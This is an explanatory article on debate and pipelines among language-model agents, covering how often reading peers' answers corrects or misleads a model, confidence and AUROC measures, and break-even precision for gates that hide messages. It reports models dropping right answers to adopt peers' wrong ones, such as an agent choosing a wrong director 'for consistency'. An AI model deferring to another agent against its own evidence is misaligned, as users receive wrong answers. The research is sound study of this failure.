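# Runtime correctness signals and verification in multi-agent language model systems

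## What is peer discussion between language models, and what does uniform exposure mean?

In peer discussion, language model agents read one another's answers or reasoning and may then change their own. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. Discussion can help because one agent may notice what another missed, but it can also mislead an agent that was right. A system in everyday use has no list of correct answers to show which of these happened.

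*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with tools (such as web search or code execution), a memory, and a rule for choosing its next action based on what has happened so far. A single-agent system has one such agent, even if that agent rereads and criticises its own work. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that exchange messages or share a memory.

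Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by which agents can exchange messages. In an independent layout, the agents work alone and a final component combines their outputs. A centralized layout has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and collects the results. In a decentralized layout, every agent exchanges messages with every other. A hybrid layout has an orchestrator but also lets some agents message each other directly. The independent layout is a useful comparison because it produces several answers without the agents reading each other's work.

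### Debate in rounds

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure that later studies adopted, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. With three agents and two rounds, they reported 85% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 77% for a single agent and 81% for a majority vote without discussion.

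The word "debate" has an older use in the field. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, trace it to a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems, in which a judge follows a structured argument and looks for contradictions. The newer kind has no judge. Wynn and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. This is its initial answer.
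2. Each agent then receives the question again, together with its own previous response and the responses of all the others. The prompt asks it to use their reasoning as advice and to give an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds, two in their experiments.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the answer of the system.

If the responses are too long for the model's input, a further call to the model summarises them first.

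Studies differ in what an agent gets to read, which matters when comparing their results. The agents of Wynn and colleagues see full explanations. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) show a model six one-line statements such as "I go with (B)", with no reasons. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) shows only a tally of how many peers chose each option, sometimes with their average confidence. The last two studies simulate the peers. The experimenters write the messages, so they can control the social pressure by choosing how many peers are wrong, but this leaves out the arguments that live agents would make.

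### The pipeline

In a pipeline, each agent's output feeds the next, and the last agent's output is the result, with no rounds or vote. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline's smallest unit, a handoff between two agents. The upstream agent drafts an answer. The downstream agent receives the draft along with its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database description, and writes the final answer.

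The downstream agent usually sees the draft before it has answered anything, so it has no initial answer on record. Gong and colleagues had to construct one by running the agent three times per question on the same evidence with the message hidden. They counted a question as one the agent could solve alone if at least two of the three answers were right. In a study of pipelines, a correct answer that a message overturned may therefore be one the agent would have given without the message but never gave in the run itself.

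### One question, three agents

Du and colleagues show a debate over a multiple-choice problem about a cube. Each of the six faces carries a positive integer, and each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001. The task is to find the sum of the face numbers, and the options are 18 (A), 13 (B), 1001 (C) and 31 (D). The sum over the corners equals the product of three smaller sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, those three sums are 7, 11 and 13, and the face numbers add up to 31 (D).

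| | Initial answer | After reading peers, run of Du and colleagues | After reading peers, invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A, wrong | D, right | D, right |
| Agent 2 | C, wrong | D, right | C, wrong |
| Agent 3 | D, right | D, right | C, wrong |
| Vote | three-way tie | D, right | C, wrong |

In the real run, agents 1 and 2 each make a beneficial revision, changing a wrong answer to the correct one, and together they turn a tied vote into a correct one. The last column is a made-up example of the opposite outcome. Agent 1 still makes a beneficial revision, but agent 3 makes a harmful one, switching from the right answer to agent 2's wrong answer, and the vote goes to C. One agent is right before the discussion and one is right after it, so a count of right answers would show no change.

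Hu reports a harmful revision from an actual run. When asked why an ice cube melts in a hand, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered correctly that heat moves from the hand to the ice. After receiving the answers of three peers, which had all picked the reverse, it switched to theirs.

Qu and colleagues measure these two kinds of change as rates. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong. The beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. In the invented run, the harmful rate is one in one and the beneficial rate is one in two. Because the denominators differ, subtracting one rate from the other does not give the net change in accuracy. Suppose that agents start out right on 90 questions in 100. A harmful rate of 10% then means that nine right answers become wrong, while a beneficial rate of 50% means that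 only five wrong answers become right. Neither rate counts cases where an agent swaps one wrong answer for another.

### Uniform exposure

In the standard debate every agent sees every peer's message on every question, whatever the quality of the message. This is uniform exposure. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, write the procedure down formally. Let y(i, t) be the answer of agent i in round t, x the question and N the number of agents. From the second round on,

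R(t) = { y(1, t−1), …, y(N, t−1) } and y(i, t) = D(x, R(t)),

where D stands for the model's act of revising. The pool R(t) has no index i. All agents read the same pool, and nothing in the formula depends on whether an answer in it is likely to be right.

In all-to-all debate, N agents together read N(N−1) messages in each round, which is six for three agents and ninety for ten. Kim and colleagues measured an overhead of 263% over a single agent for this kind of debate, compared with 58% for agents that never read each other's messages.

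A designer can drop uniform exposure for reasons unrelated to correctness. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a system for creative tasks that maps all responses to points in a space of meanings and, to increase variety, shows each agent only the few peer responses furthest from its own. A system that answers factual questions needs a way to favour correct messages, which is harder to obtain.

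### No answer key at runtime

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers use the key to label a revision harmful or beneficial, so every rate in the literature depends on it. "Runtime" refers to the situation of a deployed system, which has no answer key and must decide what to do with an answer before anyone knows whether it is right.

In one set of tests, Gong and colleagues used the answer key to find the questions the upstream agent got wrong, then removed its messages on those questions. They present the gain as an upper bound because a real system would have to detect the errors without the key, and would do so imperfectly.

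Correctness signals are measurements that a running system can make without the answer key and that indicate how likely an answer is to be right. Hu lists several that come from the model itself: the confidence it states in words or numbers, the probability it assigned to the text of its answer, and the pattern of activity inside the network, which only someone with access to the model's internals can read. Other signals come from outside any single agent, such as disagreement among the agents or the result from a verifier. A verifier can be a test, a tool, a proof checker, a source lookup, or a separate model that judges the answer from outside the discussion.

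### Where a gate can stand

A gate is a rule that uses a correctness signal to allow or block a discussion, a message or a revision. A system can apply it in three places.

Before a discussion starts, a gate determines whether the agents should have one. The system in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) identifies how the parts of an argument relate to each other. It sends a case to debate only when the lead agent has low confidence in its prediction, which happens in 14% of cases. The other cases keep their first prediction and need no further computation.

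*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes a gate, trained by reinforcement learning, that controls whether agent i can use agent j's response in the next round, for each ordered pair of agents. Uniform exposure is the special case in which every agent can use every other agent's response. In a pipeline, the same gate would control whether the draft reaches the downstream agent.

A gate on the final answer determines whether the system keeps a revision. Hu calls such a rule a brake. It scores each revision by how likely the revision is to be harmful, and the system returns to the initial answer when the score is high. A gate on the final answer can also reject both answers and escalate the case to a person or a stronger process.

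In the invented cube debate, a gate on messages could have kept agent 3 from seeing agent 2's answer, and a gate on the final answer could have restored agent 3's answer, D. Blocking the whole discussion would have left a three-way tie. Confidence can also affect a debate without blocking anything. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that some methods use confidence to trigger a debate, while others show it as a weight on each claim, either to the agents or to the component that combines their answers.

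### Four measures of a signal

A gate can be no better than the signal it uses, and a signal can be good or bad in more than one way. For example, suppose two made-up signals, A and B, each assign confidence scores to the same ten answers, six right and four wrong.

| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 97% |
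| 4 | right | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | wrong | 80% | 93% |
| 6 | right | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | right | 40% | 94% |
| 8 | wrong | 40% | 92% |
| 9 | wrong | 40% | 91% |
| 10 | wrong | 40% | 90% |

**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Signal A has it: four of the five answers at 80% are right, and two of the five at 40%. Signal B is badly overconfident, with an average score of 94.5% on answers of which 60% are right. (Real measurements need far more than ten answers. The usual one, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.)

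**Discrimination** is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical scale. B discriminates better here because it scores every right answer above every wrong one, if only by a point or two. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite extreme, a signal that always reports the average accuracy. It would report 60% for each of these ten answers, so it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one answer from another.

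**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Signal A ranks 12 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and ranks 2 incorrectly, so its AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Signal B has a perfect AUROC of 1. The constant signal ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

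A gate needs a cutoff as well as a ranking. **Precision** is the share of answers flagged at that cutoff that are actually wrong. If a gate flags every answer for which signal A is below 50%, it flags answers 6 to 10. Three of those five are wrong, so its precision is 60%. With signal B, a 50% cutoff flags nothing, but a 93.5% cutoff flags exactly the four wrong answers. A poorly calibrated signal can therefore still work well in a gate, if someone has already found the right cutoff using answers known to be right or wrong.

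A gate's precision, the share of its alarms that fall on wrong answers, also depends on how often the upstream agent is wrong. The gate on signal A catches three wrong answers in four and wrongly flags one right answer in three. In the experiments of Gong and colleagues, the upstream agent was wrong on 61.3% of database queries but on only 13.3% of one set of questions that require combining several facts. A gate with signal A's detection and false-alarm rates would have a precision of about 78% on the queries and about 26% on the questions.

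## How often does reading peers' answers correct a model, and how often does it mislead it?

When all its peers agree on a wrong answer, a small open model abandons a right one in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When they all agree on the right answer, it corrects a wrong one in 5% to 98% of cases. These ranges are so wide that an average is a poor guide to any one model. Some of these changes would also happen without peers.

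### When all the peers agree

In one experiment, Qu and colleagues measured both how often peers' answers corrected a model and how often they misled it. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and then answered again. In the mixed condition, three peers picked the right answer and the other three each picked a different wrong one. In one unanimous condition, all six picked the right answer, and in the other, all six picked the same wrong one.

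| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

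On average, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful revision by 47 percentage points over mixed peers, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of beneficial revision by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but this does not hold for every model in the table. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, and Gemma rarely changed its answer. For Mistral, right peers had the larger effect, raising beneficial revision by 16 points, while wrong peers raised harmful revision by 10.

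The choice of baseline also widens the gap, because the mixed group already favors the right answer. Three of its six peers back that answer, and at most one backs any given wrong answer. Switching to unanimous right peers adds three votes for the right answer. Switching to unanimous wrong peers adds at least five votes for one wrong answer and removes all three for the right one. Comparing the two unanimous conditions directly, with six votes each way, shrinks the gap to 63% against 52%.

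Qu and colleagues caution that answers without arguments may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not to show it how to solve a problem. They also caution that the two rates come from different questions, and the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder.

When the model's own answer was already wrong and its peers unanimously gave a different wrong answer, it also switched to theirs in 57% of cases. This makes a wrong answer more likely to win a vote, because errors that would have been split among several answers are concentrated on one.

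Changes in the models' stated confidence did not distinguish harmful revisions from beneficial ones. On a scale of 1 to 10, confidence fell by an average of 0.46 after harmful revisions when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and by 0.45 after beneficial revisions when peers unanimously gave the right one.

### Changes that happen without peers

In another condition, all six simulated peers said they were unsure. The models still changed 25% of their answers, so asking a model again can change its answer even when no peer offers an alternative.

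Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these changes from the ones that peers cause. They gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. On 1,040 of those, each agent answered again in three separate runs that all started from the same initial answer:

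- In the first run, it reconsidered alone.
- In the second, it saw its peers' answers without reasons.
- In the third, it saw their answers and their reasons.

The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw the peers' reasons. The 51% figure alone therefore greatly overstates the peers' influence, because the agents changed many answers without seeing any from peers.

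Hao and colleagues attributed a change to peers' answers only if the agent kept its initial answer when it reconsidered alone, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing what its peers had answered. Agents kept 3,277 initial answers when they reconsidered alone, and they switched 29% of these to a peer's answer. Hao and colleagues attributed a change to peers' reasons only if the agent had also kept its initial answer when it saw the peers' answers without the reasons.

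| What the agent saw when it changed | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In the first row, corrections outnumber new errors by 1.6 to 1. The ratio falls to 1.2 to 1 with peer answers and 0.9 to 1 with peer reasons. The lower rows contain only answers that survived the earlier steps, so they are not a fair sample of all answers. Still, most of the net gain in this experiment came from the second look, not the peers.

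The 37% figure covers only questions on which identical copies of the model had disagreed, where its answers are least settled, so it is not a general rate of instability. On all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

How often answers change also depends heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro questions with disagreement, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it saw its peers' answers. In both models, peers caused almost as many right-to-wrong changes as wrong-to-right ones (39 and 40 for DeepSeek, 37 and 39 for Qwen). These are the newest models in the controlled experiments here, but neither is a flagship, so this work does not measure how often the leading models of 2026 mislead or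 correct one another.

### How many peers agree with the agent

Unlike Qu and colleagues, Hao and colleagues found that reading peers' answers corrected agents more often than it misled them. Among GPT-4o agents that had kept their answers when alone, those with a wrong answer and at least one correct peer switched to the right answer more often than those with a right answer switched to a wrong one. Agents that start out right usually have more peers who agree with them, so Hao and colleagues also matched the two groups on the number of supporting peers. The rates were then 33% for beneficial switches and 24% for harmful ones when agents saw only answers, and 40% and 32% when they also saw reasons.

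The breakdown by support shows where the two studies agree. Each agent had four peers.

| Peers who shared the agent's initial answer | Harmful switch, answers only | Beneficial switch, answers only | Harmful switch, with reasons | Beneficial switch, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
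| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

An agent that no peer agrees with is in much the same position as the models in Qu and colleagues' study that faced unanimous peers, and harmful switches are again more common than beneficial ones. When such an agent was right and read its peers' reasons, it gave up its answer 96% of the time, though this figure is based on only 98 cases. Part of the gap follows from the set-up, because a lone right agent can copy only wrong answers, while a lone wrong agent may copy either the correct peer or another wrong one. When at least one peer agrees with the agent, beneficial switches are more common than harmful ones.

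Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern in debates among other models. Agents were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it, and became less likely to drop it with each additional agent that did.

A wrong agent is also unlikely to be corrected unless some of its peers are right. Of the GPT-4o agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% faced a majority of correct peers. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that an agent had got wrong and used the answer key to vary how many of its four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 6% with no correct peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. A single correct peer therefore seldom corrected the agent, even though discussion should be most valuable when one agent has noticed what the others missed.

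### What reasons add

Peers' reasons might help a model tell good advice from bad, and Qu and colleagues listed their absence among the cautions about their result. In the matched comparison above, however, reasons made peers more persuasive but not more reliable, raising beneficial switches by about 7 points and harmful ones by about 8.

Hao and colleagues also tested reasons for a wrong answer directly. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed prone to being misled, told the model that it had first given the right answer, and showed it one peer who gave a fixed wrong one. Only the presentation changed:

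| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that does nothing to solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. The way Hao and colleagues chose the cases makes these shares higher than an ordinary debate would produce, so the comparison between rows is more useful. Empty text swayed GPT-4o but made DeepSeek less likely to switch than a bare claim did. A false argument that addressed the question misled all three models most. The messages also differed in length, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the quality of the argument.

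### Whether the group's answer improves

A system acts on the group's final answer, so individual corrections matter only if they change the result of the vote. Wynn and colleagues compared the accuracy of the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate in ten groups of three agents, which used different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. It fell in seven groups on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and rose in six on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

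The score for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, changed by less than a point on every test, which is within the margin of error. The largest gain was 5.6 points on MMLU, for the group with one agent of each model. Wynn and colleagues did not have agents reconsider alone, so their figures combine the effect of reading peers' answers with that of a second attempt.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made that missing comparison. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds under three conditions. In debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and rationales. In self-correction, it received the same kind of prompt with only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it read rationales that agents had written for unrelated problems. The team's answer was the most common one. The teams took two tests, GSM-Hard,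 which replaces the numbers in grade-school math problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, which draws on five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

| Model and test | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated rationales | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
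| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on mathematics compared with a single attempt, but so did self-correction, which involves no peers. Self-correction beat debate in all six rows and used less than half as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, which determine its running cost). The gap between debate and the better of the two controls was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama. Five of the six rows are based on only 100 questions, which the teams answered three times.

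Even unrelated rationales did better than debate in five rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that a model may pick up useful habits of calculation from reasoning about other problems, so this control is not pure noise. The result still suggests that debate gained no advantage from the relevance of the peers' messages.

Ministral's collapse on mathematics is the clearest case of harm. Agents with a right answer in one round lost it by the next round 70% of the time, while agents with a wrong answer corrected it only 11% of the time. Qwen's rates on the same test were favourable, with 7% of right answers lost and 19% of wrong ones corrected, but its team still did worse than under self-correction.

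The accuracy of individual agents helps explain this. After debate, 56.1% of the Qwen agents' answers were right, compared with 54.0% after self-correction. The vote added 2.7 points in the debating team and 7.0 points in the team whose members worked alone. The same reversal occurred with Llama on both tests. A vote removes errors when agents make different ones. Debate improved the individual answers a little, but it also made the remaining errors more alike, so the vote removed fewer of them.

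Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on 4,900 questions. On the questions where agents disagreed, individual accuracy was 42% after they reconsidered alone and 46% after they read their peers' answers and reasons. Over all the questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, because peer reasons turned 107 group answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. Reading peer reasons also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

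### Confidence after a debate

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, the models were already overconfident before any exchange, and most of their confidence scores were at the maximum of 100. After three rounds, mean confidence under debate was between 1.2 points lower and 1.6 points higher than under self-correction. The paper also reports that debate inflates confidence, which is a broader claim than these figures support.

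The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after self-correction in all six rows of the table. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, agents with right answers were 4.2 points more confident than agents with wrong ones after self-correction, and 1.4 points more after debate. For Ministral on mathematics, the difference was 5.9 points after self-correction and 1.9 after debate. A gate that uses confidence would therefore have a weaker signal of correctness after discussion than after agents have reconsidered alone.

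Agreement, unlike confidence, rose in Qwen and Llama teams. The share of agents giving the most common answer was 8 to 21 percentage points higher after debate than after self-correction. In Ministral teams, this share barely changed on MMLU-Hard and fell on mathematics.

### Evidence in favour of discussion

In some of the smaller experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, however, debate improved accuracy. With Qwen3-8B in its "think" mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, debate reached 90% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 87% for self-correction and 86% for a vote on the initial answers. The agents changed few answers, and in the second round they made over five times as many corrections as new errors. On mathematics, the same model did slightly worse with debate than with the initial vote.

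A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50% after self-correction, far above what either model scored when debating its own copies. The same team did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard, and each test used only 100 questions. Using a larger model did not make debate better than self-correction. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger version of the main model, scored 58.6% on mathematics with debate and 63.0% with self-correction.

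Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that debate fails because of how designers set it up. They study error detection, in which two models check a third model's output for mistakes, usually with a judge that reads their exchange. They calculated that if each pair always settled on the right verdict whenever either model had it, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better model alone, depending on the pair and the task.

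That range is a loose upper bound. The verdict is yes or no, so whenever two models disagree, one of them must be right. Two coin flips would show a reduction of 50%, because each is wrong half the time but both are wrong only a quarter of the time. The calculation shows that different models make different mistakes, but not that discussion can reveal which model is mistaken.

To explain why debates fail to collect this gain, Chen and colleagues model a judge who adds up evidence. Let Y be the correct verdict, 1 or 0, and let X be what the judge knows before the debate. If Λ(0) is the judge's starting belief on a logarithmic scale of odds, then messages m(A) and m(B) change it to

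Λ = Λ(0) + l(A) + l(B), where l(A) = log [ p(m(A) | Y = 1, X) / p(m(A) | Y = 0, X) ]

and l(B) has the same form. The fraction compares how likely debater A is to send this message when the verdict is 1 and when it is 0. If A would send it either way, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the message should not move the judge. Competitive debate can end up there, because a debater who wants to win argues for its assigned side whatever the truth. In a debate that aims at consensus, the messages may start out informative, but the agents drop the disagreements that would have changed the verdict. Chen and colleagues observed strong agents giving up correct judgments in this way when their partner was weaker.

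Their alternative asks debaters to supply missing evidence, concede correct points and look for flaws in their own claims. An exact-match check confirms that each quotation appears in the source. Chen and colleagues report that, averaged over six pairs of different models, this was the only debate format they compared that beat the stronger model working alone. The mathematical argument assumes a judge that weighs every message perfectly, and they acknowledge that real judges do not. The quotation check is also a small verifier, so the improvement does not come from conversation alone.

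### Prompts that discourage switching

If wrong peers are the problem, a designer might try to make agents more careful. Qu and colleagues tested two common prompts. One asked the model to think step by step before each answer. It cut harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers from 64% to 37%, but it also cut beneficial revision under unanimous right peers from 53% to 33%. The other prompt asked the model to reflect on the whole exchange after its second answer. It lowered the same two rates to 41% and 33%. (The starting rates are slightly higher than in the first table because they include runs in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".)

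Across all conditions, reflection reversed 48% of harmful revisions but also 30% of beneficial ones. Wynn and colleagues instead told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. Harmful revisions did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

Hao and colleagues used information available after the initial answers to train one model to predict which agents would switch to a peer's answer and another to predict which would make a harmful switch. The first had an AUROC of 0.80 and the second only 0.66. When they discouraged switching in the 20% of cases with the highest predicted chance of a switch, harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably change.

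A separate test used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when working alone. Among the fifth of these agents with the highest predicted risk, a prompt urging independence cut harmful switches by 14 points and raised accuracy by 15. A deployed system has no answer key, so it would need another correctness signal to select these agents.

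## How accurate must a gate be before it does more good than harm?

A gate that hides peer messages helps only if enough of the messages it hides are wrong. Gong and colleagues put the minimum share at about 66% for database queries and about 94% for one set of encyclopedia questions in the pipelines they tested. The minimum depends on how much the receiving agent gains when a wrong message is hidden and how much it loses when a correct one is hidden.

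### What one upstream message does

Gong and colleagues held the downstream agent's evidence fixed and varied only the upstream message. They replaced it with a neutral placeholder, showed it as written, or reversed its conclusion. Real systems often lack evidence as good as the downstream agent had, such as the full description of a database or the passages that contain the answer.

Of the five benchmarks, BIRD tests writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages to answer questions. Five models served as receivers, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5. In the main runs, GPT-4o-mini wrote the upstream messages.

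Across all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, the receiver could solve the question alone in 2,667 cases. It got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong after reading the upstream agent's message. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi on BIRD. These rates include questions that the upstream agent got right, so they understate the danger of a wrong message. On BIRD, the upstream draft was wrong for 92 queries. GPT-4o-mini could solve 17 of these alone, but it got 11 of the 17 wrong after reading the draft.

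In an audit of 82 overturned answers, the receiver had adopted the upstream agent's wrong answer in 77 (94%). Confusion alone would have produced more varied errors. One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. The evidence gave Wang's birthplace as Hong Kong and Richter's as Connecticut. DeepSeek, the receiver, chose Richter when it worked alone, but the upstream agent chose Wang. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then also chose Wang "for consistency".

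Gong and colleagues checked whether something other than the content of the message could explain these changes:

- **Source label.** They took 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini could solve alone and the upstream agent had got wrong. GPT-4o-mini lost 17 of them when the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, 16 when it named an unverified tool, and 18 when it named no source. An instruction to put the evidence first still left 16 losses. With no message, it lost one.
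- **Timing.** Having the receiver answer before it saw the message did not protect it from wrong messages.
- **Second attempts.** Both versions of a HotpotQA test included a review step, but only one showed the message. On questions with a wrong upstream answer, three receivers together were right only without the message in 47 cases and right only with it in 5.

Hao and colleagues found that models change many answers when they are simply asked again. Both versions here included the same extra attempt to control for this, so the message accounts for the difference.

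Experiments that reversed the conclusion support the same finding. On the three benchmarks that combine several passages, correcting a wrong conclusion raised accuracy by 23 to 46 points, and corrupting a right one lowered it by 36 to 72 points. The rewriting also altered some of the reasoning, so Gong and colleagues ran a narrower test that changed only the final answer and at most one sentence. These edits overturned 12 of 48 right answers for GPT-4o-mini on LBMusique but only 1 of 33 on BIRD.

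### The break-even rule

Suppose that removing a wrong message raises accuracy by g points on average, and removing a right one lowers it by l points. For a gate with precision π, the average change per removed message is

πg − (1 − π)l,

which is positive only when

π > l / (g + l).

If g and l are equal, the gate needs a precision above 50%. If a right message helps three times as much as a wrong one harms, the gate needs a precision above 75%.

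Medicine has long used the same rule. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds L / (L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy patient and P is the profit from treating a sick one. The doctor applies this rule to each patient separately. A gate that worked the same way would remove a message only if that message's probability of being wrong exceeded the threshold, which requires calibrated probabilities. Precision is an average over everything the gate removes, so it can exceed the threshold even when the gate removes some messages it should have kept.

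The values of g come from the test in which Gong and colleagues used the answer key to remove only wrong messages, so these recovery figures assume perfect knowledge of the errors. Their appendix also gives the average change from removing the message on every question. If e is the share of upstream answers that are wrong, that average equals eg − (1 − e)l, which can be solved for l. On BIRD,

−1.3 = 0.613 × 10.9 − 0.387 × l, so l = 20.7.

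The same arithmetic gives the loss on the other two benchmarks, all with GPT-4o-mini as the receiver:

| | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream answers that are wrong (e) | 61.3% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Gain from removing a wrong message (g) | 10.9 points | 6.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Average change from removing every message | −1.3 points | −7.7 points | −21.8 points |
| Loss from removing a right message (l) | 20.7 points | 18.9 points | 25.4 points |
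| Break-even precision, l / (g + l) | 66% | 74% | 94% |

A gate that deletes every message has a precision equal to the upstream error rate. On BIRD, that precision is 61%, just below the 66% a gate needs to do more good than harm, and the loss in accuracy is small enough to be noise. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the precision is 13%, far below the 94% needed, and accuracy falls by more than 20 points.

The gains are small because removing a wrong message leaves the receiver to answer alone, and it could solve few of these questions that way. This also limits a perfect gate, one that removes every wrong message and no right ones. Such a gate would raise accuracy over all questions by e × g, which is 6.7 points on BIRD, 2.9 on LBMusique and 0.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

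The 94% figure is also uncertain because it depends on a gain measured on only 16 questions. One more right answer among them would raise g to about 8 points and cut the break-even precision to 76%. In a separate run on the same 16 questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 17.1 without the message and 18.5 with it. Those scores would make g negative, so no precision would be high enough for the gate to break even.

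### From precision to detector quality

Since precision varies with the error rate, a designer must convert the break-even precision into a demand on the detector itself. A detector's detection rate is the share of wrong messages it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right messages it flags. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of wrong to right messages among those it flags is

π / (1 − π) = [e / (1 − e)] × [detection rate / false-alarm rate].

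At break-even the left side equals l / g, so the detection rate must exceed the false-alarm rate by a factor of at least

(l / g) × (1 − e) / e.

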